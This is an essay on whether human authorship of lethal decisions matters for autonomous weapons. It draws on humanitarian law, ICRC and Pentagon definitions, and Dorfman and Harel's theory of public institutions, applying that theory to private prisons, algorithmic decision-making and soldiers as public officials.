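# Human Authorship of Lethal Decisions and Autonomous Weapons

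## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades and are now building far more capable ones. Most of the public argument about them is about whether they would kill more of the wrong people than soldiers do. A smaller, more philosophical argument is about whether a human decision before a killing would matter even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

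Suppose a brigade is fighting for a district where enemy fighters move among farms and some of the farmers have stayed. An officer at headquarters could watch aerial video and choose whom to strike, or the brigade could send armed drones that search the district and select targets with their own software. Everyone knows, from long and honest trials, that the drones would do as much damage to the enemy as the officer would and would wrongly kill fewer people. Is anything lost by letting the drones decide?

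The quick answer is no, because some people whom the officer would have killed by mistake will survive, and it is hard to tell them that the officer should have decided instead. Still, many people feel that something is lost, but they disagree about what. Some think of the person killed, some think of the soldier who no longer has to choose, and some political philosophers think of the citizens in whose name the army acts.

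### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after activation, sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a stored general description of a type of target. The person who activates the weapon therefore knows what type of target it should strike, but usually not which one, or exactly when and where.

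An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC considers a landmine a rudimentary autonomous weapon because a footstep sets it off and nobody chooses the victim, though the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s, flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it and explodes. Many weapons that use AI are also not autonomous. As Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, software may perform some of a weapon's functions while people perform the rest, and the functions that matter most morally are selecting a target and firing at it.

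A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition for that reason. Its pilot may be on another continent but still picks the target and fires. The drone remains outside the definition even if software handles take-off or navigation, or if its missile steers itself after launch towards a tank the operator has already picked. The Pentagon calls such a missile semi-autonomous.

It is harder to tell whether a person selected the targets when the operator picks a group. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "tanks of this model" is too general to count as a selection. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive,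 the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the directive leaves unclear whether a person selected those tanks, even though the situation is an ordinary one.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack to a person. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons, which is reasonable, because nothing happens until somebody acts. But an officer working quickly down a ranked list may contribute very little to the choice of targets, so a system can fall outside the definition even when a person decides almost nothing.

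Governments have also used "autonomous" more strictly. When Enemark gave his evidence, the UK government reserved the word for a system that could understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action without human oversight. Existing weapons do not seem to meet this definition, so a government using it could deny having any autonomous weapons while owning several that the Pentagon would count as autonomous.

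### Where the person stands

Writers on the subject usually place the human in one of three positions relative to a loop. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack before it happens, which is called human authorisation. Strictly speaking, a weapon used this way is not operating autonomously. A person *on the loop* supervises a weapon that selects and attacks targets, and can stop it. When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes after launch, perhaps because the radio link has been lost or the designers never provided one.

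Approval and supervision can look alike to the operator, who may have the same screen and the same few seconds to decide in both cases. But if the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, whereas a supervised weapon, which the operator can only veto, goes ahead.

The operator's position relative to the loop depends on orders as much as on engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. The same aircraft could therefore be autonomous under one set of standing orders and semi-autonomous under another.

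The drones in the opening case, which hunt people among farms, would be a large step beyond ordinary practice. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor in real time, that they typically attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that most operate where there are no civilians. Such drones are conceivable, however. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets with no operator involved. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in June 2026, describes an expected shift in revised American targeting doctrine, from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. No treaty deals specifically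 with these weapons. A News reported that the governments discussing one agreed in November 2026 to keep talking for two more years.

### Accuracy, blame and authorship

Arguments about the opening case tend to run together three things that can come apart.

Accuracy means how reliably a method of choosing targets limits strikes to those who may rightly be attacked. An engineer might use the word more narrowly. A missile that lands within a metre of its aim point but on the wrong house is precise, but the decision to strike that house was inaccurate.

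Having someone to blame means that, after a wrong, there is a person whom a court or a grieving family can fairly hold to account.

A decision to kill has human authorship when it is some person's own judgement, for which that person can answer. An officer who studies a figure for ten minutes, mistakes a hoe for a rifle and fires is the author of that killing, even though the judgement was wrong.

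An army could easily blame someone for a lethal decision they did not author. Suppose it made a rule that the colonel who signs for a batch of autonomous drones will be punished for whatever they do. There would always be somebody to punish, but the colonel never judged that a particular person should die, and may have had no way of knowing that the drones would select that person. Enemark uses the word "scapegoat" for someone who is blamed in this way when they were clearly unable to understand or intervene in what the software did, and doubts that such an arrangement is fair or addresses the source of the wrong.

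Authorship can also be present when there is nothing to blame anyone for. If the officer correctly identifies an enemy gunner and kills him lawfully, the gunner's brother could still ask her why she did it, and she could tell him what she saw and why she thought it was enough. If the drones had killed the same gunner, somebody could explain why the brigade launched them, and an engineer could perhaps reconstruct which readings matched which profile, but it is doubtful that anyone could say "I judged that he should be attacked". Better machines should reduce the worry about blame, which is mostly about errors, but not the worry about authorship, if it is a real one.

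Human authorisation does not guarantee authorship either. A person who approves forty strikes in a few minutes, with no information beyond what the software displays, has authorised all of them but may not have judged any of them. However, the ICRC insists that a human always takes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon, whatever the weapon's promoters say about machines "deciding". If that is right, perhaps the person who launches the weapon is the author of what follows, and the opening case has an author after all.

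### Who may lawfully be attacked

The usual standard for "wrongly kill" is international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, whatever its cause. The ICRC sets out the three of its rules that matter most here.

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Combatants stop being lawful targets when they surrender or when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them defenceless. Civilians become lawful targets only if they take a direct part in the fighting, and only for as long as they do so. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank will nearly always qualify, but a civilian truck may qualify while it carries troops to the front and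 stop qualifying once they get out.

Being a lawful target has little to do with guilt. A reluctant conscript is as lawful a target as a keen volunteer. Whether someone is a lawful target can also depend on facts that no sensor measures directly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he means to help the other side, because he is then taking part in hostilities, but not if he wants the weapons for personal gain. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk.

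*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker makes this comparison before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee. Some civilian deaths are therefore lawful, so a count of civilian deaths may include killings that were not wrongful.

*Precaution* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC infers that a commander may sometimes have to choose a weapon that allows human intervention instead of an autonomous one. In the opening case, however, the same rule seems to favor the drones, because they would spare more civilians.

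The ICRC holds that these rules require the people who plan and launch attacks to make a judgement about the particular context. With an autonomous weapon, they must make that judgement when they activate it. They must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a user could be satisfied of that when the targets are people. This claim is mainly about what machines and their users can reliably do, and the ICRC explicitly leaves the ethical objections for separate treatment.

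### Value apart from results

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it brings about, and non-instrumental value when it is worth having apart from its outcomes. For example, a hired writer might produce a better apology than the person who did the harm, and it might soothe the injured party more effectively. Many people would still rather have the offender's clumsy apology because the offender wrote it. They may be wrong to prefer it, but their preference doesn't come from a mistake about which apology has better effects.

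A human decision to kill could have instrumental value because the officer might notice a surrender that software misses. Enemark collects several instrumental arguments for autonomous weapons from the ethical debate, including that software doesn't feel fear or anger, which often drive atrocities. One reply he reports is that machines that fight faster than people can follow might make conflicts escalate more quickly, leading to more war even if each attack is cleaner. Someone could oppose autonomous weapons for that reason without thinking that human authorship has any value of its own.

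Enemark contrasts outcome-focused arguments with agency-focused ones, which rest on the claim that only human beings can make moral decisions. A critic making an agency-focused argument may say that a sensor can detect a rifle but cannot judge who is carrying it, or why. The critic may be predicting that the machine will shoot the wrong people, which is an objection about accuracy. Or the critic may mean that even when the machine shoots the right person, nobody has made a moral judgement about him, and that this is bad in itself. Only the latter objection still applies if the machine turns out to be reliable.

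This is why philosophers often stipulate that the machine is at least as accurate as the person. If the machine were worse, everybody would have a reason to prefer the officer, and we could learn nothing about authorship from that preference. If the two are equally accurate and have the same effects on escalation and everything else, any reason to prefer the officer must come from something other than results. If the machine is better, keeping the officer means that more people die, and defenders of human authorship have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to preserve it.

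The stipulation is a large assumption, because the law requires a lot of anyone who selects a human target, and it is not a prediction about real weapons. Someone could accept that human authorship has no value of its own and still oppose every autonomous weapon an army is likely to field in the next few years, on the ground that these weapons will not work well enough.

If there is a non-instrumental reason to favour the officer, we still need to know how strong it is. It might be decisive, so that no gain in accuracy could justify handing over the choice. It might be weighty but overridden once keeping the officer would lose more than a certain number of lives, which is the threshold view. Or it might be slight, enough to favour the officer over a machine that performs equally well but not enough to justify even one additional wrongful death. If the reason is slight, the brigade in the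 opening case may send the drones.

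## Political theory: decisions made in citizens' name

Some political philosophers think that if the brigade sends the drones, the loss falls on the citizens it fights for. This seems strange at first, because most citizens will never hear about the strike, and none of them would have picked the target even if the decision had stayed with the officer. Making sense of the claim requires an account of what officials give citizens besides competent work.

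Two Israeli legal scholars, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, have spent more than a decade developing such an account. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), they argue that public institutions have non-instrumental value because only those institutions can speak and act in the name of the people they govern. Volokh rejects the theory in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026) but ranks the book among the most sophisticated attempts of its kind. Dorfman and Harel developed the theory mainly for lawmaking, prisons and contractors, where its strengths and weaknesses are easier to see than on a battlefield.

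### On people, for people, in their name

A boss who orders the staff to work on Saturday decides *on* them. A parent who picks a school decides *for* the child, and however wise the choice, it is still the parent's. A tenants' delegate who accepts terms from the landlord that the tenants would have accepted themselves decides *in their name*. The tenants can say "we agreed to this", and if the terms turn out to be hard on the family in the basement, the others can't blame the delegate alone.

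Dorfman and Harel think a legitimate state relates to its citizens roughly as a delegate relates to the tenants the delegate represents. In their view, officials who decide in the citizens' name do not rank above them in the way that bosses and parents rank above the people they direct, because the citizens are deciding through the officials.

*Perspectivism* requires public decisions to reflect citizens' perspectives, or at least be consistent with them. In the passages Volokh quotes, this requires deference, which means the representative must be willing to replace her own judgements, worldviews or essential features with those of the citizens, and must have some process that can identify theirs.

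*Attributability* means that the decision counts as the citizens' own, so they bear a limited responsibility for it. Nobody may blame or prosecute a citizen for what her government did, but she ought to take some responsibility for it and cannot stay indifferent. If a court jails an innocent man, anybody has a reason to protest, wherever the court is. Dorfman and Harel think a citizen of the court's own country has an additional reason, because the court jailed him in her name.

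Public authorship therefore requires more than that an officer author the shot she orders. She must also hold office and decide for the citizens, who on this theory also author it. Dorfman and Harel are mostly concerned with the citizens' authorship. In their view, the official matters because individuals have no other way to make binding decisions about the general interest.

Dorfman and Harel call the value at stake *public autonomy*, meaning a controlling influence over the norms and policies of one's political community, as distinct from private autonomy, which is control over one's own life. The term comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but they put representation in place of his condition that all citizens could assent to a law in open discussion. If a wise foreign administrator gave a country excellent laws and didn't interfere in anyone's private life, Dorfman and Harel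 would say that the inhabitants were still unfree, because somebody else made their laws. Readers who would be happy with this arrangement will probably find little appeal in the rest of the theory.

### Why better performance does not settle the matter

The usual defence of public institutions is that they do certain jobs better than anyone else. One version emphasises efficiency and treats the state as a central planner that supplies things markets would undersupply, such as national security. Another treats the state as a trustee, which is loyal to citizens because its role commits it to their interests, whereas a company pursues its own.

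Dorfman and Harel object that both virtues are comparative, so they justify preferring officials only while officials perform better than the alternatives. If a contractor became cheaper and just as careful, or if engineers built an AI system that served the general interest more faithfully than ministers do, the same reasoning would favor the contractor or the AI system. A trustee's duties can bind a company or constrain software just as well as they bind a civil servant.

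Dorfman and Harel also can't rely on history to reserve certain jobs for officials, because private parties have done those jobs too. The East India Company ruled territory, and private ships captured enemy merchant vessels with official permission well into the nineteenth century. Private persons collected taxes and sometimes assessed them. In the United States, private clubs and companies put out fires, and the federal government employed no more than 4,000 civilians around 1800. Dorfman and Harel therefore need a moral argument that some of these jobs should belong to officials.

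A comparative reason may be good enough. Patients choose surgeons by comparing them and don't miss a deeper account of what surgeons are. Dorfman and Harel acknowledge that some theorists would see no shortcoming here, and say that their own conviction rests on a deeply held intuition that public institutions can be valuable in themselves. That intuition explains why they looked for a non-instrumental value, but it is not much evidence that there is one. A reader who doesn't share it has to judge the theory by how well it explains other things.

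Someone who counts only consequences could also worry about the same losses. In a review on Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Bill Edmundson discusses an objection that the legal philosopher John Gardner put to Dorfman and Harel. Gardner said that someone could admit that a company is better at detaining people and still object to what happens to the political system once companies do the detaining. He feared that oversight by money would slowly replace oversight by voters. Similarly, a ministry might get better decisions from software but find twenty years later that it no longer employs anyone who could make them. That would be a serious loss, but an instrumental one that a careful enough comparison of consequences would include.

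### Where the theory parts from democracy and from Kant

Dorfman and Harel distinguish decisions made "in our name" from decisions made democratically. They contrast their view with procedural theories, on which a decision binds people because they were entitled to take part in it as equals. They regard an equal procedure as at best a means, and one that can even be oppressive. In their view, voting is worth having when it brings decisions closer to citizens' perspectives, and citizens can be mistaken about what their own fundamental values imply.

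Procedural democrats also ask whether each citizen has the same power as the others. Dorfman and Harel are more concerned with the distance between citizens and the officials above them, which may remain even when citizens have equal votes. They give majority rule no moral weight of its own, since a decision would be hard to attribute to the large minority who opposed it.

Dorfman and Harel's view is also close to that of Immanuel Kant, who placed political authority in an "omnilateral will", very roughly the united will of the people. Kant held that this will is necessarily united, whether or not actual people agree. Dorfman and Harel agree with him that no private person can hold political authority over others. But they say that, on one interpretation, the omnilateral will is a worldview that citizens could have had, and they insist that an authority must endorse the worldview citizens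 actually have.

Both departures make the theory more compatible with machine decision-making than it first appears. If elections are only a way to match decisions to what people really believe, a better way should be welcome, and software might provide one.

### The argument against privatisation

Dorfman and Harel wrote about private contractors before they turned to algorithms. Their 2013 article, *The Case Against Privatization*, relies on a distinction between conforming to an order and executing it. Suppose a court sentences a woman to two years in prison, and a neighbour who has read the judgement locks her in his cellar for two years on prison food. She has had the confinement that the court ordered, but everybody would agree that the state has not punished her. Dorfman and Harel think the same is true when a private jailer holds her under contract.

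The reason has to do with discretion. A prison sentence doesn't settle when guards should search a cell, who goes into isolation, or what happens to a prisoner who won't eat, so somebody has to decide. A person who decides by her own judgment, however competently, shows what Dorfman and Harel call *fidelity by reason*, and her acts remain hers. Her acts are the state's when she decides from the polity's point of view, which they call *fidelity by deference*.

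Deference is hard to practise because a warden can't constantly consult the minister. She can't look up the state's point of view either, since there is "no such ready-made perspective lying out there". Dorfman and Harel answer that officials belong to a *community of practice*, a group that together forms a shared view of what the public interest requires. The practice must also have an *integrative form*, which means that politicians can guide it, intervene in it and revise its norms. A warden who works within such a practice acts for the state even if no politician has heard of her.

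Dorfman and Harel draw two conclusions from this, one much stronger than the other. The stronger is that some goods are *inherently public*: their value depends on who provides them, so a private provider can't supply them at all. Their main example is punishment, because it expresses a community's condemnation of a crime, which only someone who speaks for the community can do. They think the same of war, at least when a state fights for a legitimate interest of its own such as self-defence. For other goods, *Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) makes the milder objection that privatisation cuts the link between citizens and decisions and weakens their sense of shared responsibility. A government may accept that harm for a large enough gain, but there is no such trade-off to make if private punishment is impossible.

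The stronger conclusion depends on a particular view of what the good is. Volokh quotes the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, who also opposes privatisation, as saying that the argument offers nothing to people who think punishment is mainly about rehabilitation or desert. If prison exists to make prisoners less likely to offend, it matters much less whether the state or a company runs it.

### A private prison before the Israeli Supreme Court

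In 2004 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, amended the Prisons Ordinance so that a private corporation would, for the first time, run one of the country's prisons. The human rights division of a law college challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court of Israel in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009). The petitioners argued that giving a company powers of imprisonment was in itself a disproportionate violation of prisoners' rights. They also feared that a private prison would violate those rights more often than a state prison would.

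The court struck down the amendment by eight votes to one. According to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court bans for-profit prisons* (2009), the court's president, Dorit Beinisch, objected to transferring basic powers of law enforcement and imprisonment to a for-profit corporation. In Volokh's account, the judges considered it critical whether a jailer acts mainly from a public or a private interest, and they found a violation even assuming that both kinds of prison would treat inmates identically. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court prohibits privately run prison* adds that Beinisch found that the money the state would save did not justify the harm to the prisoners' rights. The chairman of one of the companies that had won the tender said they had already invested 235 million shekels in building the prison.

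Justice Levy, the only dissenter on the Supreme Court of Israel, thought the state had only exchanged its powers for powers of supervision. He thought it was too early to say whether a private prison would violate rights disproportionately, and wanted the law tested in practice first. In the majority's view, no test of conditions inside the prison could have settled the matter.

The Israeli Supreme Court found a wrong in who does the job, apart from how well they do it. However, its ruling only partly supports Dorfman and Harel, because much of the reasoning concerns profit, while their argument covers charities as well as companies. In *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, Medina sets out a reading on which the court was really worried about consequences, and assumed without looking for evidence that the culture of for-profit organisations creates a risk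 of abuse. Volokh similarly complains that the judges compared an ideal civil servant with a purely mercenary contractor, when a contractor might be a former prison official who cares about the work.

The court also found that the prison violated the prisoner's rights, whereas Dorfman and Harel's theory is about the citizen's authorship. Feeley, in *The Unconvincing Case Against Private Prisons*, reads the judgement as resting on a state monopoly over punishment, which fits their theory better, though he rejects the argument. Thorburn, in *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion*, finds Harel's case against private punishment incomplete and builds a different one on a republican theory of government, so even people who think the prison was wrong evidently disagree about why.

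### What a contract could fix

Volokh's main objection is that a government could write the missing features into the contract by reserving the right to overrule the firm at any time and to dismiss it without compensation. Dorfman and Harel concede that a private firm's employees would count as public officials if they joined a practice of the right form and deferred to the state on everything. They call this possibility "fantastic" because the firm would have to abandon its own purposes. Volokh replies that firms agree to all sorts of terms if paid enough, and that the firm's purpose is to earn the fee.

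Volokh seems to be right that their target isn't privatisation in the usual sense, because they define "public" by function, so a company could in principle be public and a corrupt ministry private. He also points out that prison systems, police departments and militaries are often very good at resisting reform, and that citizens might watch a controversial contractor far more closely than they watched a government agency.

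None of this refutes the theory, but it changes what the theory protects. A decision is the citizens' own because it is made within a practice that politicians can correct, not because the person making it wears a uniform or draws a government salary. An army unit that ignores its civilian leaders would fail that test even if it used no autonomous weapons.

### From contractors to algorithms

Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, the last chapter of the book, apply the theory to software that decides in place of officials. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

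1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good they are.
2. Public decisions are like this, because part of their value lies in being the decisions of all the citizens.
3. A decision is the citizens' own only if they can discuss and debate it openly. That requires transparency, "particitability" (the authors' coinage, for openness to participation) and challengeability.
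4. AI algorithms often fail these conditions, or don't meet them well enough.
5. The failure is structural and will not pass as the technology improves.
6. Decisions by AI algorithms therefore cannot count as public, and their extensive use undermines the citizens' authorship.
7. This bears on whether it is legitimate and desirable to use AI in place of public officials.

The final step gives governments a reason to weigh against an algorithm's advantages, but doesn't forbid them to use one. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want software to assess benefit claims if it wrongly refused far fewer people. The seven steps don't settle how much accuracy governments should give up to preserve citizens' authorship. They are compatible with a threshold view and with the view that authorship is only a tie-breaker.

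This is hard to reconcile with the idea of inherently public goods. If punishment requires someone who speaks for the community, then an algorithm that sentences offenders isn't punishing them, however accurate it is. But sentencing by algorithm might sometimes be justified if authorship is only one consideration among several. Dorfman and Harel need the first, stronger claim if they want to rule out a machine that makes fewer mistakes, and that claim depends on a contestable view of each good.

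The argument also depends on the claim that algorithms fail the three conditions for structural reasons, since the fact that many fail doesn't show that all must. That claim is more plausible for some conditions than for others. Engineers can make a system easier to inspect, and a law can give people a right to contest its outputs. It is harder to say what it would mean for citizens to take part in an algorithm's decision, but most citizens don't take part in a parole board's decisions either.

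Justifiability may be a better condition than transparency. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, use the term for an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, and argue that this serves people better. A prisoner denied parole presumably wants to know why he should stay in prison, and he won't learn that from a printout of the model's workings. If Muralidharan and Savulescu are right, a system could remain obscure and still give people what they wanted from transparency.

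That weakens the argument, but perhaps doesn't defeat it. A good lawyer can justify a correct decision that a judge reached by tossing a coin. The justification would show that the decision was right, but not that anybody judged the case, let alone that the citizens did.

### Rival accounts of what the machine lacks

Some writers raise similar worries without claiming that citizens author public decisions. *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg, 2022) starts from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea that citizens must be able to *see* that the state treats them as equals. This requires officials to give reasons that connect the law to the facts of each case, and the people affected need access to those reasons.

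Machine learning threatens both requirements. The police may fine a driver for his measured speed, but not for driving a model of car that is popular with speeders. Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg think a risk score for reoffending is uncomfortably like fining a driver for his model of car, since it measures how closely a defendant resembles people who reoffended and got caught. The reasons for a system's output are also hard to determine. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that people can't read as rules, researchers only partly understand why such networks work, and the owners may keep the details secret.

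Still, Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg do not conclude that a person must make every decision. A police officer who matches a driver to the photograph on his licence rarely explains how she recognised him, so a roadside camera that does the matching is no worse. They would accept machine learning in public authority if the decision to introduce it is itself public and reasoned, and if people can appeal to a body that doesn't rely on automation. This requires human judgement at the beginning and end of the process, but not in between. The arrangement is sensible for fines and benefits, but it works less well for lethal decisions, because the person killed cannot appeal.

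Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, stays closer to Dorfman and Harel. She too thinks of public administrations as communities of practice, in which officials argue with one another and with elected representatives, and much of what they know is tacit. This is how they keep track of what a divided public thinks its interests are. Machine learning models use a different kind of knowledge and play no part in these arguments, so the more an office relies on them, the weaker its connection to the public becomes.

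Frost expects the problem to remain after engineers have dealt with bias and unexplained outputs, so her account stays relevant longer than one that rests on opacity. She also argues only that the publicness becomes "impoverished", which need not mean that it vanishes. But her account assumes that there was a lively practice to begin with, and she draws on empirical studies to argue that there can be. An office where clerks work through a quota of files and never speak to one another would lose less.

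On all these views, human approval adds little by itself. Gadi Perl, a colleague of Harel's at the Hebrew University, argues in *Beyond the Human in the Loop* that the usual regulatory insistence on a human in the loop does not adequately protect fundamental rights, and proposes an adapted form of due process. For Frost, an official who approves a model's outputs with no colleague to argue with and no time to disagree would presumably be a poor substitute for the practice she describes, because the public would have little part in authoring the decision even though a human authorised it.

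### Can citizens adopt an algorithm as their own?

If a parliament debates for a year, publishes the software and passes a law under which an algorithm decides who gets parole, the algorithm's decisions are arguably the citizens' decisions.

Using a simple enough program surely doesn't change who authored a decision. If a statute sets out a tax formula, nobody loses authorship because a computer does the sum instead of a clerk. Parole is different because no statute can say in advance which prisoners are ready for release. A statute can name aims and relevant factors, and training on past cases settles the rest. The legislators voted for the aims, but they did not choose the numbers that separate one prisoner from another, and most of them could not have said what those numbers would imply for any prisoner.

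Dorfman and Harel argue that a polity that hires contractors is responsible for deciding to privatise, choosing the firm and monitoring it, but that none of this makes up for the control it has given away over how the firm acts. The same argument could apply to a polity that delegates decisions to an algorithm.

Dorfman and Harel's objection to private contractors does not transfer easily to algorithms, though. They object that a contractor holds a right against the state. Within the terms of its contract, it may pursue its own ends, even if this does some harm to the general interest. They accept independent bodies such as an election commission, which politicians can't direct from day to day, because a commission has only a mandate that the polity may revoke. An algorithm holds no right against the state either. Its vendor may, but a government can write its own software, and parliament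 can alter it or switch it off. By this test, the parole algorithm resembles the election commission more than the prison company.

Volokh thinks the exception for independent bodies threatens the whole theory. If the polity may give up political control whenever it judges that this serves the general interest, he sees no reason why it may not do so with contractors. The same reasoning could also allow delegation to algorithms. Dorfman and Harel might answer that a commission still consists of people, who belong to a practice and can explain to a parliamentary committee what they did. This is a reasonable answer, but it bases the theory on the presence of people who exercise judgement rather than on political control. Dorfman and Harel would then need to show why such judgement matters even when it is insulated from the citizens.

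Adopting an algorithm by law therefore gives citizens authorship of the rule, and of its results so far as the rule determines them. The more the law leaves to training, the weaker their claim to have made the individual decision. Frequent review can restore some of that claim if legislators look at what the algorithm did and change the algorithm when they disagree. A similar question of degree arises with the claim that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has already decided whom it kills.

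### A model of the citizens' own views

Suppose a government interviews every adult for many hours and trains a model on the answers. In trials, the model predicts what citizens would think about a parole case, after reflection, far better than the parole board does. This seems to satisfy perspectivism, perhaps more fully than any real government has. Are the model's decisions attributable to the citizens?

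In a passage Volokh quotes from their book, Dorfman and Harel write that people can rightly claim genuine authorship of an authority's decisions so far as it succeeds in representing them. This suggests that decisions are attributable to citizens when they are successfully represented. Dorfman and Harel's low opinion of voting supports the same reading. If elections matter only for bringing decisions into line with citizens' perspectives, the model has made elections about parole unnecessary.

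They could reply that deference is a stance, which a representative takes and a model doesn't. The model's outputs would merely conform to the citizens' views, as the neighbour's cellar conformed to the sentence. But it is hard to see what the representative's sincerity adds to other people's authorship. Volokh gives the example of a friend who honestly tries to buy the present Volokh would have chosen. The friend is still buying it for him, and Volokh wouldn't call himself the author of the choice unless it was exactly the one he would have made. If the friend's sincerity isn't enough to make Volokh the author, they need to explain why a lack of sincerity would prevent him from being one.

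A better reply starts from the earlier remark that no ready-made perspective exists. Citizens have opinions about parole in general, but none about a particular 61-year-old arsonist with a bad hip whose sister has offered him a room. Officials who decide his case have to work out what the public's view implies for him, and colleagues and politicians can tell them they got it wrong. The model extrapolates, and the government then presents the result as something citizens already thought. Even a man who correctly predicts his wife's vote at every election should not cast it for her, because the vote is hers and she might have changed her mind this time.

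That reply looks right, but it brings Dorfman and Harel close to the procedural democrats they set out to disagree with. It values citizens' chance to take part and object, in addition to any improvement in how well decisions match their beliefs. Dorfman and Harel's conditions for AI, which include participation and challenge, would fit a theory of democratic procedure better than one of accurate representation. So a model trained on citizens' views can satisfy perspectivism but fail attributability only if attributability includes something the theory elsewhere treats as merely a means.

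### Officials whom many citizens reject

Real officials are far less representative than the imaginary model. Dorfman and Harel know that citizens disagree deeply, so they require only that an authority be *sufficiently* representative. A citizen can be adequately represented overall while losing on particular decisions, and people who disagree about substance may still agree on procedures.

Volokh answers that each of these concessions makes it less believable that citizens author anything. He concludes that representative government always acts for people and never in their name. This seems too sweeping, because people who voted against a government sometimes speak of what "we" did, with shame as well as pride, and they feel no such shame about what a foreign government did. Attributability describes that feeling fairly well, whether or not the theory justifies it.

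However, the lower bar creates a problem when officials are compared with machines. Suppose 45 per cent of citizens would reject a typical decision of the parole board, and only 30 per cent would reject the algorithm's. If the board is representative enough, the algorithm can't be disqualified for being too far from citizens' views. Dorfman and Harel would have to give up the idea that officials are valuable because they see the world as citizens do, and rely instead on the practice around the board and on its openness to correction.

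The theory offers even less reason to prefer human officials in an authoritarian state. Volokh notes that officials who enforce the law for their own benefit, with no deference to the citizens, are not "public" in Dorfman and Harel's sense. A state with such officials would lose no public authorship by replacing its police with machines. A policeman's ability to refuse to shoot may well be a reason to keep human police, but that reason concerns consequences or conscience and does not come from Dorfman and Harel's theory.

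Juries pose the opposite puzzle, because they have neither the community of practice nor the integrative form, yet hardly anyone thinks a jury's verdict is less public than a minister's order. Jurors apply their own sense of what is reasonable and have no duty to defer to anyone else's. As Volokh observes, they don't coordinate with other juries, and a politician who tried to guide them would be guilty of jury tampering. Dorfman and Harel don't explain why people still regard verdicts as public.

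One possible explanation is that people value having fellow citizens look at the case, make up their own minds and live with the result. Someone who thinks so would probably not replace a jury with a program that predicted its verdicts perfectly. That would be a reason to keep a human decision even where the person deciding represents nobody very well, but the reason would depend more on judgement and conscience than on representation.

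## Does the argument extend from public offices to killing in war?

Nothing a state does to people is graver than killing them, so if some decisions have to be the citizens' own, the decision to kill seems likely to be one of them. But the officer in the opening case, unlike a prison warden or a parole board, decides mostly about people who are not citizens of her state, and this difference matters to Dorfman and Harel's theory.

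### Killing as an act of state

A soldier who shoots a sentry has done something that would be murder in peacetime. If the enemy captures him, they may hold him until the war ends, but they may not prosecute him for the shot if he kept to the laws of war. This protection, known as combatant immunity, covers both sides. In *Soldiers as Public Officials*, Thorburn (2019) gives the example of the German soldiers who invaded Poland in 1939, whom the rule would protect just as it protects the Poles who fought back. He explains the immunity by arguing that soldiers are public officials. Their killings in war are acts of the state, and no other state has the moral standing to punish them. He doesn't think the invaders' conduct was justified, or that a rule this important can rest on a forecast that immunity prevents more harm than it causes.

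Private violence gets no such protection, even in a better cause. In *The Difference Uniforms Make*, Kutz (2004) imagines Sergeant Blue, whose army invades a small neighbour for its oil. Blue kills the guards at a refinery and is captured. His captors must treat him as a prisoner of war, though he would be a murderer if he had killed the guards to rob the refinery's office. Kutz compares him with Gray, a volunteer who joins the resistance to the invasion. She intends to attack only military targets, but she wears no uniform. The invaders catch her before her first raid and imprison her indefinitely as a criminal.

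The case for extending the theory to war starts from this contrast. If a killing in war goes unpunished because it is the act of a political community, something has to connect the community to the killing. Blue provides that connection because he holds an office and acts under orders on his country's behalf. When a drone picks the target, part of the connection seems to be missing.

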